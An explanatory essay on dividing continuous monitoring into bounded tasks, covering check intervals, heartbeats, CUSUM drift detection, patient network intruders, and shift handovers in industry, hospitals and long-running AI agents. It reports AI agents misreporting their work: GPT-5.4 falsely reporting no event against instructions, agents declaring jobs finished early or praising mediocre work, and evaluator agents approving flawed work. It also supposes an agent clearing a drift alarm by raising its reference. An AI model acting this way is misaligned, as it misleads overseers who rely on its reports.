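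Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If one check in 1,000 fails by chance on a healthy server, checking every five minutes gives a false alarm about every three and a half days. Requiring two failures in a row reduces this to about one every nine and a half years, if the chance failures are independent. Waiting for the second failure also adds five minutes to every outage.

The best interval depends on what a check costs. Let c be the cost of a check, d the cost of an hour's downtime, and M the average time between failures. Checking costs c/T per hour, and waiting for the next check costs about dT/2M per hour. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives:

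T = √(2cM/d)

If downtime costs $1,000 an hour and a check costs one cent, the best interval between checks for this server is about eight and a half minutes. If a language model does the checking at $1 a time, the best interval rises to about 85 minutes. An operator who wants quick detection therefore has a good reason not to use the model for routine checks.

### Heartbeats, watchdogs and who watches them

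A machine that has lost power can't report it. Engineers therefore have each machine send a regular message, called a heartbeat, while it is working, so that another program can treat silence as a sign of failure. Kubernetes' *Node Status* describes how each machine in a cluster renews a small record every 10 seconds. If the programs that manage the cluster receive no renewal for 50 seconds, they mark the machine's status as "Unknown". This happens 40 to 50 seconds after the machine fails, depending on when it last renewed the record. A shorter limit would detect failed machines sooner but would also mark more machines as "Unknown" because of brief network trouble.

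A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one machine. It counts down and restarts the machine if it reaches zero, so the main program has to keep resetting it. The program should do so only after completing some useful work. If a separate routine resets the timer, it may keep doing so after everything else has frozen.

Heartbeats can cause failures. Barletta and colleagues describe an incident in which a fault stopped machines from reporting, and Google's automatic scaling system deleted and recreated large numbers of them, although they were running their applications correctly. Kubernetes now stops removing work from machines if all of them appear unhealthy, since the fault may be in the reporting. This is sensible even if all the machines have failed, because there is nowhere else to move the work.

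The volume of heartbeats can also be a problem. Kubernetes' *KEP-589* explains that each heartbeat used to add a record of sometimes more than 15 kB to the cluster's data store, which comes to 90 MB a minute for 1,000 machines. This helped fill the store until it rejected all further writes.

Something also has to watch the program that listens for heartbeats. Kubernetes can keep standby copies of its main control programs, and its *Leases* page explains that the same kind of record that carries heartbeats is used to choose which copy is in charge. But all the copies depend on one data store. Barletta and colleagues distinguish an outage from a "stall", in which applications keep running but the cluster can no longer react to changes. During a stall, users may see nothing wrong until the next machine fails. In more than 85% of their experiments, the user received no error message.

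Short gaps in monitoring matter little. According to *Operational Memory Architecture for Kubernetes* (2026), the program that manages applications on a machine loses its health-check timers when it restarts and typically needs 15 to 60 seconds to recover. Long gaps can cause much more downtime. Suppose the program that checks the server every five minutes crashes once in 10,000 hours, and a person comes every 30 days to restart whatever has stopped. If the server fails while the checker is down, the server stays down until the person arrives. Availability then falls from 99.9% to about 99.2%. The checker crashes only a tenth as often as the server, but its crashes lead to about seven times as much downtime as all the outages it detects.

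A second program that checks the first one every hour would remove nearly all of this extra downtime. It might crash too, but if it is equally reliable and the person also checks it every 30 days, the remaining loss is about 0.01% of the time. Every watcher could have its own watcher, but each new one adds much less than the last. This depends on the watchers failing independently. If both programs run on the same machine, one power failure stops them both, and adding more programs there would help little.

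### Language-model agents that have to wait

Some conditions take more judgement to check than whether a server is responding. An operator may want to know when a customer reports a payment problem, for example, and a language model can recognise such a message however it is worded. But agents built on these models have been poor at waiting. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes agents that either give up after a few attempts or check so often that they use up the limited amount of text they can work with.

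SentinelStep repeats a set of actions at intervals until a condition is true. After each check, it returns the agent to a saved state so that the record of earlier checks doesn't build up. In early tests, SentinelStep raised the success rate from 5.6% to 33.3% on one-hour tasks and from 5.6% to 38.9% on two-hour tasks.

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, is a larger test with 100 tasks on ten simulated websites, including email, a calendar and stock trading. Events such as new messages and price changes happen on a schedule, whatever the agent does. In 38 "passive" tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event and tell the user. In 42 "active" tasks, it also has to do something, such as opening messages or applying for a job. In the other 20, the "no-operation" tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes if it hasn't reported anything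 when time runs out. These tasks penalise agents that announce success near the end without having seen the event.

They gave each of three models two ways of waiting. With the sleep tool, the agent pauses for a chosen time and then looks again. With the wait_for tool, an ordinary program does the watching:

1. It saves the text of the page.
2. Every second, it compares the current text with the saved text.
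3. If it finds a new change, it asks the model whether the condition is now true. It waits at least 10 seconds between questions at first, and up to 60 seconds on a busy page.
4. It returns control to the agent when the model answers yes or the time limit expires.

It also reloads the page every few minutes in case the page doesn't update by itself. The tasks lasted up to 10 minutes, with these results:

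| Model and tool | Passive (of 38) | Active (of 42) | No-operation (of 20) | All (of 100) | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 35 | 21 | 19 | 75 | $0.23 |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 29 | 25 | 14 | 68 | $1.17 |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 24 | 5 | 19 | 48 | $0.13 |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 20 | 6 | 20 | 46 | $0.29 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 19 | 10 | 19 | 48 | $0.01 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 15 | 15 | 19 | 49 | $0.02 |

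The wait_for tool was cheaper than sleep for every model. With sleep, agents often paused for only 5 or 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. GPT-5.4 reacted slightly faster with sleep (a median of 42 seconds after the event, versus 52 with wait_for), while the other two models reacted faster with wait_for.

Maldaner and colleagues then stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes for GPT-5.4. It passed 69 tasks with wait_for at a median cost of $0.48, and 56 with sleep at a median of $4.65. One task with sleep cost $31.15. The cost of successful tasks rose steadily with the length of the wait under sleep but stayed roughly level under wait_for. Most failures with sleep came from stopping too early. In the 10-minute version, GPT-5.4 had sometimes stopped watching and reported that the event hadn't happened, although its instructions were to keep looking until it did. All three models are now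 well behind the best available, so the pass rates are probably out of date, but the advantage of calling the model only when something has changed should remain.

With the simple watcher, wait_for, all three models did better on passive tasks and worse on active ones, a split the totals don't show. The differences on active tasks are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but the tool's design may also contribute. It watches one page, so it can't detect a message that appears only after someone opens another conversation.

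It can also miss an event that happens after the agent last looked but before the tool saves the page. The saved text then includes the event, so it never shows up as a change, and the agent finds it only by looking at the page again. A controller that acts only on notices has the same weakness.

SentinelBench tests waiting, which is only part of maintenance. Every task ends when the agent reports an event or when time runs out. Some tasks involve several events, such as following the next four artists to appear, but none requires the agent to repair something and then keep watching indefinitely. The no-operation tasks come closest, since the agent has to keep watching to the end, but an agent that had frozen or was watching the wrong page would also pass them. Most events also leave lasting evidence, such as an email that stays in the inbox. Maldaner and colleagues defer brief events, such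 as a share price that dips and recovers, to future work.

### Where the watching has gone

When an operator splits "keep the server up" into triggered, bounded tasks, a simple loop does most of the monitoring. Scheduled checks catch problems whose notices were lost, a threshold determines when silence counts as failure, and a person checks that the monitoring still works. This is an improvement for many conditions. A loop that compares two numbers uses almost no computing power, doesn't become less reliable from fatigue or drift towards another goal, and has no incentive to preserve itself, but someone has to choose in advance what it compares.

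Such a loop can miss faults that cause no crash or error. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a controller for the MongoDB database failed to create a security certificate, so the parts of the database began to communicate insecurely, but nothing crashed and no error appeared. The testers found the fault by comparing the final state of the whole cluster with that of a normal run. This comparison covers more than any single trigger, but it requires a normal run to compare with and works only if the certificate appears in the records. The loop can also miss slow deterioration, because readings can worsen for a long time without crossing a threshold.

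Failures that nobody anticipated can also last much longer than the availability formula suggests, because people have to work out the repair too. Barletta and colleagues report that a Kubernetes update at Reddit changed the labels on some machines, causing a network failure that took a cluster down for 314 minutes. That is more downtime than a 99.9% availability target allows in seven months.

Preventive work needs its own triggers. An operator can start a clean-up when a disk is 80% full, or schedule a renewal a month before a certificate expires. Each of these is a bounded task, but somebody first has to realise that disks fill and certificates expire. The repair agent won't foresee these problems, because it runs only after a failure and stops when the server is back.

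An operator could add one more bounded task, such as "spend an hour every Friday looking for risks that have no trigger". This task has a schedule and a time limit, but no good success test. If the agent reports that it found nothing, the server may be in good order or the agent may have searched badly, and the operator can't tell which from the report.

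## Slow drift and patient attackers between checks

A server can pass every check for a year and still end up much slower. Suppose a web page takes 200 milliseconds to load, and a program measures the load time once a week and raises an alarm if it has risen by at least 5% since the week before. If the load time rises by 1% a week, the alarm never goes off. After a year the page takes 336 milliseconds to load, which is 68% longer (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68), and after two years it takes 563 milliseconds.

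The program misses the rise because it compares each reading with one that has already risen. Checks can also miss a lasting change that is small compared with the normal variation between readings, or trouble that starts and ends between two checks. Checking more often is a good remedy only for the last of these.

### Baselines that move

A baseline is the value a check compares a reading with. If the program used the original 200 milliseconds as its baseline instead of last week's reading, it would raise the alarm in week five, at 210 milliseconds.

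A common compromise is to move the baseline part of the way towards each new reading. NIDES, an early intrusion detector from the research institute SRI, took a similar approach. It learned each computer user's normal behaviour and flagged significant deviations from it.

Suppose the baseline moves a fraction λ of the way towards each reading, and the readings grow by a fraction g every week. The readings then settle at a fraction g/λ above the baseline. With λ = 0.1, a rise of 1% a week leads to a gap of 10%, which sets off an alarm set at 5%. But a rise of less than 0.5% a week never triggers the alarm, even though it can add up to almost 30% a year. A smaller λ catches slower drift, but only a fixed baseline catches all of it. An intruder who knew how such a detector worked could increase their activity slowly enough for the detector to learn it as normal.

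Fixed baselines go out of date, so meteorologists keep two baselines. A climate "normal" is an average over 30 years, and since 2015 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has moved the period forward every ten years, according to its page on the subject. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* explains that people who forecast peak energy load or recommend crops need recent figures. For tracking climate change, however, WMO still recommends 1961–1990, because each update of the moving normal builds some of the warming into the baseline. A server operator could likewise use a moving baseline to detect sudden faults and a fixed one to detect drift.

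Organisations also move their baselines, often without anyone deciding to. The physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, describes how this happened at NASA. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. Those flights had returned safely, so officials took them as evidence that the next one would too. When the gas had eroded a third of a seal's radius, they claimed a safety factor of three, because a seal in a test had failed only when the damage was one radius deep. Feynman answered that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam on a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor. He also found that the criteria in flight reviews often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness". The sociologist Diane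 Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents, attributed such drift to people looking for cheaper and easier ways to work, because each small saving can bring the organisation closer to the limit of safe operation.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* describes up to five successive briefings on the boosters before a launch. Extra briefings add little if all of them accept the last flight as the standard. Passing each check separately also doesn't mean that the whole is in order. After the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, a task group assessed how NASA had carried out each recommendation for returning to flight. In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven of the group's members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned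 that these individual assessments might give an impression of accomplishment that didn't reflect the whole effort.

### Readings judged one at a time

A fixed baseline is enough to catch a rise that keeps growing, because the rise eventually crosses any threshold. A small change that stays small is harder to catch. If a page's load time normally varies by 10 milliseconds either way, no single reading can show that the page has become permanently slower by 5 milliseconds.

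Factories have long used control charts for this sort of problem. The simplest kind raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the readings usually spread. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, points out that this three-sigma chart considers only the current reading and so throws away useful information from recent ones. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps that information in a running total:

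Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

Here yᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which reading i exceeds the reference mean, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. The total starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. A second total does the same for readings that are too low.

Without the allowance k, the total would wander further from zero over time by chance. Subtracting k makes the total tend to fall while nothing is wrong. The reset to zero keeps a long healthy period from building up a large negative total that a new fault would have to cancel before setting off the alarm.

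Lawson's textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through 15 simulated readings with a reference mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From reading 8 onwards, the true mean is higher by about 1.3 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the total develops as follows:

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
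| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The CUSUM chart raises its alarm at reading 12, the fifth after the change. A three-sigma chart raises none, because no reading is above 65 or below 35. Reading 4, the highest of the 15, came before the change. It raised the CUSUM total to 2.13, but the total fell back when the next readings were normal.

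The chart also gives a rough idea of when the trouble began. Bourazas dates the change to the reading after the total was last at zero. In this run the total was last at zero at reading 1, so the rule gives reading 2, which is six readings too early.

For the same settings, the chapter gives the average number of readings before each chart raises an alarm:

| Lasting shift in the mean | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM chart |
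|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one reading a week, the three-sigma chart takes about three years to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and the CUSUM chart takes about nine months. The CUSUM chart also raises fewer false alarms. It is slower only for large shifts, so people often run both charts side by side. According to Bourazas, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no chart with the same rate of false alarms is faster on average at detecting the size of shift the CUSUM chart is tuned to.

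### What the operator has to store and defend

A CUSUM chart only needs to store one running total for each direction, but that total has to be kept from one check to the next. A bounded task that starts from nothing each time can't compute it. With a tool like SentinelStep, which resets the agent after every check, somebody would have to store the totals elsewhere.

If a monitoring program takes weekly readings and resets its total to zero after every four, those four readings must average more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean to set off the alarm. A lasting shift of half a standard deviation would almost never trigger it.

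Somebody also has to choose the chart's reference mean and standard deviation, usually by estimating them from a trial period. In Lawson's simulation of such estimates, the standard deviation came out too low half the time, and less than 90% of the true value a tenth of the time. Limits based on a figure that is too low produce extra false alarms, and staff who respond by adjusting a healthy process make it more variable, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called "tampering". Somewhat wider limits protect against this and delay real alarms only slightly. They don't help if the page had already slowed down or an intruder was already in the network during the trial period, because the reference values then include the fault as part of normal operation.

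Even a reference that starts out correct can drift as people revise it. Suppose the developers deliberately add a feature that makes the page 10 milliseconds slower. The alarm goes off, and somebody reasonably raises the reference mean. If they do the same after every alarm, they have turned the fixed baseline back into a moving one, much as NASA's officials did with the seals. Recording a reason for each change and comparing the reference with the original figure every year would make this harder to do by accident.

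### Events that begin and end between checks

A chart cannot show a failure that begins and ends between readings. If a server goes down for five minutes at a random time, an hourly check has a one-in-twelve chance of catching it. Checking every five minutes would catch it, so the frequency of checks does matter here.

It often takes less work to have the server, or a program in front of it, count failed requests. If the count never goes down, an hourly check can compare it with the previous figure and detect any outage during which somebody tried to use the server. The check then covers the whole hour instead of one moment, without running more often.

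Other events leave a lasting mark but no record of when they happened. Feynman describes cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. Inspectors saw no cracks after the equivalent of 1,100 seconds at full power, then found some at 1,375 seconds. The certification rule limited the blades to 1,375 seconds because nobody had found a crack earlier. But the cracks could have formed at any point after 1,100 seconds, and some later experiments produced them by 1,150. Similarly, an operator who discovers an intruder in a network today should assume that the intruder may have arrived just after the last good evidence that the network was clean.

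### Intruders who wait

Patient intruders can exploit all of these weaknesses. In what security specialists call a "low and slow" attack, they keep their activity small enough to look normal and avoid setting off alarms.

An intruder's "dwell time" is the time between their arrival and their discovery. In the 2025 investigations covered by the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got jobs inside companies, the median was 122 days, long enough to pass 17 weekly checks. Cases involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days.

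These figures probably understate the problem. Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody has found, so the most successful intruders aren't in the data. Criminals who demand a ransom also shorten the median dwell time by announcing themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Across all the investigations, the organisation was the first to detect the intrusion in only 52% of cases.

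Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. If one discovers on day 393 that an intruder has been using the BRICKSTORM backdoor, the records of the first 303 days are gone, including any record of how the intruder got in. Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, adds in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that the backdoor sits on network equipment that has little storage and can't run the usual security tools, and that it routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. A repair task that only had to get the device restarted and working would pass its final check even with the intruder still inside.

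Some intruders have stayed much longer. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners, reports signs that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies concluded that the group wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis, rather than to gather information in the usual way.

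Once Volt Typhoon had working accounts, it did very little. It mostly used legitimate credentials and tools already on the victims' systems, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that it wouldn't trigger alerts. It also deleted selected log entries and came back periodically to renew its access. In one network, it probably copied the database of account credentials from three servers over four years. The group was in effect pursuing a maintenance goal, to keep its access, through a few short tasks spread over years.

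A CUSUM chart would have helped little here, because it detects shifts in a measurement, and the group took care not to shift the obvious ones. Longer records would have helped more, provided the intruders couldn't edit them, and the advisory tells organisations to store their logs in a central system. It also urges them to hunt for similar activity without waiting for an alarm. Hunting can be a scheduled, bounded task, but like the Friday search for risks, it has no good test of success. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups were still seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure across several continents.

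### Looking more often or remembering more

The gaps between checks don't explain all of this, since someone who watches a server continuously can also miss slow change. A rise of 1% a week is about 0.006% an hour. Attention lapses on a long watch, but even someone who stayed fully attentive wouldn't notice a rise that small by comparing each hour with the last.

Under the rule in the web page example, checking more often makes gradual slowdowns harder to detect. The program raises an alarm if the load time is at least 5% longer than at the previous check. Weekly checks miss a rise of 1% a week, and hourly checks would miss much faster rises. A program that checked every five weeks would catch the 1% weekly rise at its first check, because the page would by then be 5.1% slower.

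If the reference is fixed, more frequent checks do help, but how much they help depends on whether the check remembers earlier readings. Suppose the operator switches from weekly to hourly readings and widens the limits so that false alarms stay as rare as before. Using a standard approximation that Bourazas gives for CUSUM charts, the average time to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation becomes:

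| | One reading a week | One reading an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Each reading judged alone | 155 weeks | 86 weeks |
| CUSUM chart | 38 weeks | 5 days |

Taking 168 times as many readings cuts the delay by less than half if the program tests each reading separately, because the limits have to widen from 3 to about 4.3 standard deviations. If the program keeps a running total, the extra readings cut the delay by a factor of about 50. This assumes each hour's reading varies independently of the one before, which is optimistic for a server that tends to be slow for several hours at a time. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings cuts the average interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart only the prediction errors.

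Detecting slow change depends most on the information the system keeps between checks. The frequency of checks matters more for brief events and for faults that need a quick repair. Splitting maintenance into bounded tasks can easily make drift harder to detect, though it doesn't have to. An administrator who has looked after a server for years may remember that the page used to load faster, but an agent that starts afresh with each alarm has no such memory unless somebody provides it.

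The references, running totals and logs therefore have to outlast every task that uses them, and the agents doing those tasks shouldn't be free to change them. Otherwise an agent told to clear a drift alarm could raise the reference mean instead of fixing the slow page.

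## What shift handovers show about dividing a continuous watch

Logs and running totals carry measurements from one check to the next, but someone who has watched a system for hours also knows which jobs are unfinished and which readings looked odd. Staff in hospitals, in refineries and on oil platforms must pass on this knowledge at every change of shift, and their experience gives some idea of what an operator loses by dividing a watch among separate agents.

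### Why people divide a watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test Mackworth devised. People watched a clock hand move in small, equal steps for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double step. After half an hour, they began to miss more double steps.

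Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced the decrement markedly.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Suppose a watcher at first reports 80% of real signals and raises a false alarm on 10% of other events. Later the watcher reports only 60% of real signals. Using the standard model of signal detection, the false alarms help to show why:

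| Explanation | Real signals reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| (start of the watch) | 80% | 10% |
| The watcher wants stronger evidence before reporting | 60% | 3% |
| The watcher is worse at telling signals from other events | 60% | 10% |
| The watcher ignores the display a quarter of the time | 60% | 7.5% |

In 1963, one study found evidence for the first explanation and another found evidence for the second. Klein and Feltmate point out that inattention is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the two, and in this example the false-alarm rate for inattention lies between the rates for the other two explanations. The remedy depends on the cause, since encouraging people to report doubtful signals won't help if they have stopped looking.

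The vigilance decrement is a good reason for frequent breaks, but it doesn't explain shifts of 12 hours or more, which presumably depend more on sleep and staffing. A simple program that checks a server needs neither breaks nor sleep, so there is less reason to divide its watch.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the North Sea, about 110 miles from Aberdeen. Explosions and fires destroyed it on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people, including two rescuers. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the findings of the public inquiry.

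The platform had two pumps, A and B, for a flammable liquid called condensate. One pump ran while the other stood by. Without them, Piper Alpha and two other platforms would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The inquiry's most likely account of the accident is:

1. During the day, workers isolated pump A for maintenance. They also removed its pressure relief valve for servicing and covered the open pipe with a metal plate. The plate was on the level above, out of sight of the pump.
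2. Separate permits covered the pump and the valve, and neither permit mentioned the other.
3. The valve job wasn't finished by the end of the shift. The supervisor suspended its permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how the job stood.
4. At the handover, staff discussed the pump but not the valve. The logs didn't mention the valve either.
5. Pump B failed later in the shift. The control room staff knew only about the permit for pump A's repair, so they had pump A put back into service.
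6. Condensate leaked past the loosely fitted plate and caught fire.

The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) adds that the planned overhaul of pump A hadn't started, so as far as the night staff knew, the pump was intact. The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha* reports that as little as 30 kg of condensate may have caused the first explosion. The inquiry couldn't be certain, because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

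The night staff had no reason to look for the valve's permit, because they didn't know anyone had removed the valve. The two permits were probably in different rooms. A record helps only if someone thinks to check it. The night staff would have seen a warning fixed to pump A's controls when they needed it, even if nobody had mentioned the valve at the handover.

Managers had also assumed that the permit system was working because the safety operator who monitored it reported no problems, although a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about it at headquarters that year. They had no equivalent of a server's heartbeat, a regular signal that the system is working.

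The failed handover does more to explain how the leak began than why so many people died. The fire pumps were in manual mode and nobody could reach them, connected platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down, and 81 people died of smoke inhalation in the crew quarters while waiting for instructions.

### Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers while operators were starting up a unit. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) says the night shift had begun the startup and left it for the day shift to finish. The handover was little more than a line in a log.

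During the night, the lead operator put about 13 feet of raffinate, a flammable liquid, into a 170-foot tower and also filled the connected equipment. The operator went home about an hour early without recording the completed steps. The control room log read, "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." A different operator handed over to the day shift and could add few details.

The day operator took the entry to mean that only the tower contained liquid. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and had no handover with the night shift. The day operator then added more liquid with the tower's outlet valve closed. By 1:04 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, but the gauge showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed ten minutes later, and the vapour exploded at 1:20.

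Even a perfect handover passes on only what the outgoing shift knows. The day shift would have learned from a fuller log what was already in the equipment, but the log wouldn't have corrected the gauge. It also couldn't have included the alarm failure during the night, because nobody had noticed it.

### A standard format for handovers

Accident reports can't show how much a better handover would help in general, because they cover only the cases that went badly. Hospitals provide better evidence. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied nine children's medicine programmes in the United States and Canada. They trained residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to use a format called I-PASS:

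- Illness severity
- Patient summary
- Action list
- Situation awareness and contingency plans, including what to do if something goes wrong
- Synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

They compared six months before the change with the same six months of the year after it, covering 10,740 admissions in total:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
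| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

The study had no control group, and the nurses who gathered the data knew which period they were in, so it doesn't prove that the format caused the improvement. But a causal link is plausible. The doctors who classified each incident didn't know which period it came from, and unpreventable harm hardly changed. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, while the fall in medication errors was small enough to be chance. This pattern fits a change in communication, since diagnosis depends heavily on the patient's history.

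The size of the benefit is less certain. Handovers improved at all nine sites, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one site they dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that site the overall reduction is about 17%. The programme also included workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show which part mattered most.

The researchers counted an action list as present only if it listed tasks or stated that there was "nothing to do". With this rule, which seems especially useful for any divided watch, an incoming doctor can tell an empty list from a forgotten one. On Piper Alpha, the logs looked the same as they would have if nobody had touched the valve.

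Better handovers don't always produce measurable benefits for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 handovers. Eight of the nine elements they tracked were still better after 18 months, but they found no significant change in readmissions or in the complications they measured. These outcomes have many causes besides handovers, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

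### Longer shifts with fewer handovers

If handovers lose information, hospitals could have fewer of them by making shifts longer. In 2011, US regulators instead limited first-year residents to 16 hours at a time. They later withdrew the limit, after evidence that it increased handovers and disrupted team continuity.

FIRST, one of two large trials of more flexible rules, let surgical programmes keep first-year residents on duty for more than 16 hours. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reports that the trial found no association between shift length and patients' complications. Residents on the flexible rules were less satisfied with their rest than those on the standard rules, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they thought fatigue affected safety.

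The other trial, iCOMPARE, randomly assigned internal medicine programmes to the 2011 rules or to rules with no limit on shift length, as *Assessment of Inpatient Time Allocation Among First-Year Internal Medicine Residents* explains. Its main hypothesis was that the 30-day death rate would be no worse under the flexible rules, and the results supported this. Such a result rules out an increase in deaths above a chosen margin, but it doesn't show that longer shifts are safer.

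Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomised trials. In the observational studies and trials together, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death within 30 days. The randomised trials alone showed no significant effect (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.05, where a ratio above 1 means more deaths with shorter shifts). The difference may come from comparing patients in different years, since medicine also improves over time. When the reviewers excluded studies that covered more than five years, the apparent benefit outside surgery disappeared. However, two randomised trials in intensive care suggested that shorter shifts reduced serious medical errors.

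These results don't show that handovers are harmless, because shorter shifts change two things at once. Doctors are less tired, but they hand over more often. Suppose each handover on a ward leads to two errors on average, and the hourly error rate from tiredness rises by 0.01 with every hour of a shift. The number of errors per 100 hours would then be:

| Length of shift | From handovers | From tiredness | Total | Total if handovers caused half as many errors |
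|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 25.0 | 4.0 | 29.0 | 16.5 |
| 16 hours | 12.5 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| 24 hours | 8.3 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 |

A trial comparing 16-hour with 24-hour shifts on this ward would find almost no difference, even though handovers cause more than half the errors on the shorter shifts. The figures are invented, but they show how the findings of the trials and the I-PASS study could both be correct. They also suggest that improving handovers may do more good than reducing their number, and that better handovers make shorter shifts more attractive.

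One study in the review linked the 2011 limits to 24% fewer car crashes among first-year residents, which is a reason to limit shifts even if patients do equally well with or without the limits.

### Agents that start from written notes

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent may have to spread a long job over several sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

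Anthropic described two common failures when its Claude models built web applications this way. Some sessions ran out of room in the context window partway through a feature and left it half-finished and undocumented, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, a new session sometimes saw that much of the work was done and declared the whole job finished.

Anthropic's remedy resembles a structured handover. The first session starts a progress file and lists the required features. In one example, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing. Each later session makes some progress, updates the notes and leaves the code in good order. A feature counts as unfinished until a session changes its mark, so later sessions no longer mistake missing notes for completed work.

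flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* objects that the first session does much more than an earlier shift would, because it decides what counts as done for all the sessions that follow. This is a fair point, and it means that a feature missing from the original list may stay missing.

The method suits building an application, because the work has an end and a new session can test each feature itself. A standing watch over a network has no list of features to test. The most useful note from one session might be that some logins looked odd, although none broke a rule. The next session can't test that suspicion as it would test a button, and the note may not show what looked odd about the logins.

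Software has some advantages over people here. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a complete log of each session, stored outside the context window, which the agent can search later. Whoever runs the agent could also keep an old session available to answer the new one's questions, whereas the lead operator at Texas City had gone home. But a complete log has the same weakness as the permits on Piper Alpha, because an agent that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to search the log.

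An agent's notes may also be too favourable. In a later account of building applications, Anthropic reported that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was mediocre. Having a separate agent assess the work helped, because that agent was easier to make sceptical. It still took several rounds of adjustment, since early versions found real problems and then justified approving the work anyway.

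How often agents need to hand over depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end jobs too early when it estimated that it was near its context limit, so Anthropic cleared the window and started a fresh session from a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and Anthropic went back to one continuous session in which software summarises the earlier text. This avoids a change of agent, but information is still lost because the summary, like the handover file, leaves things out.

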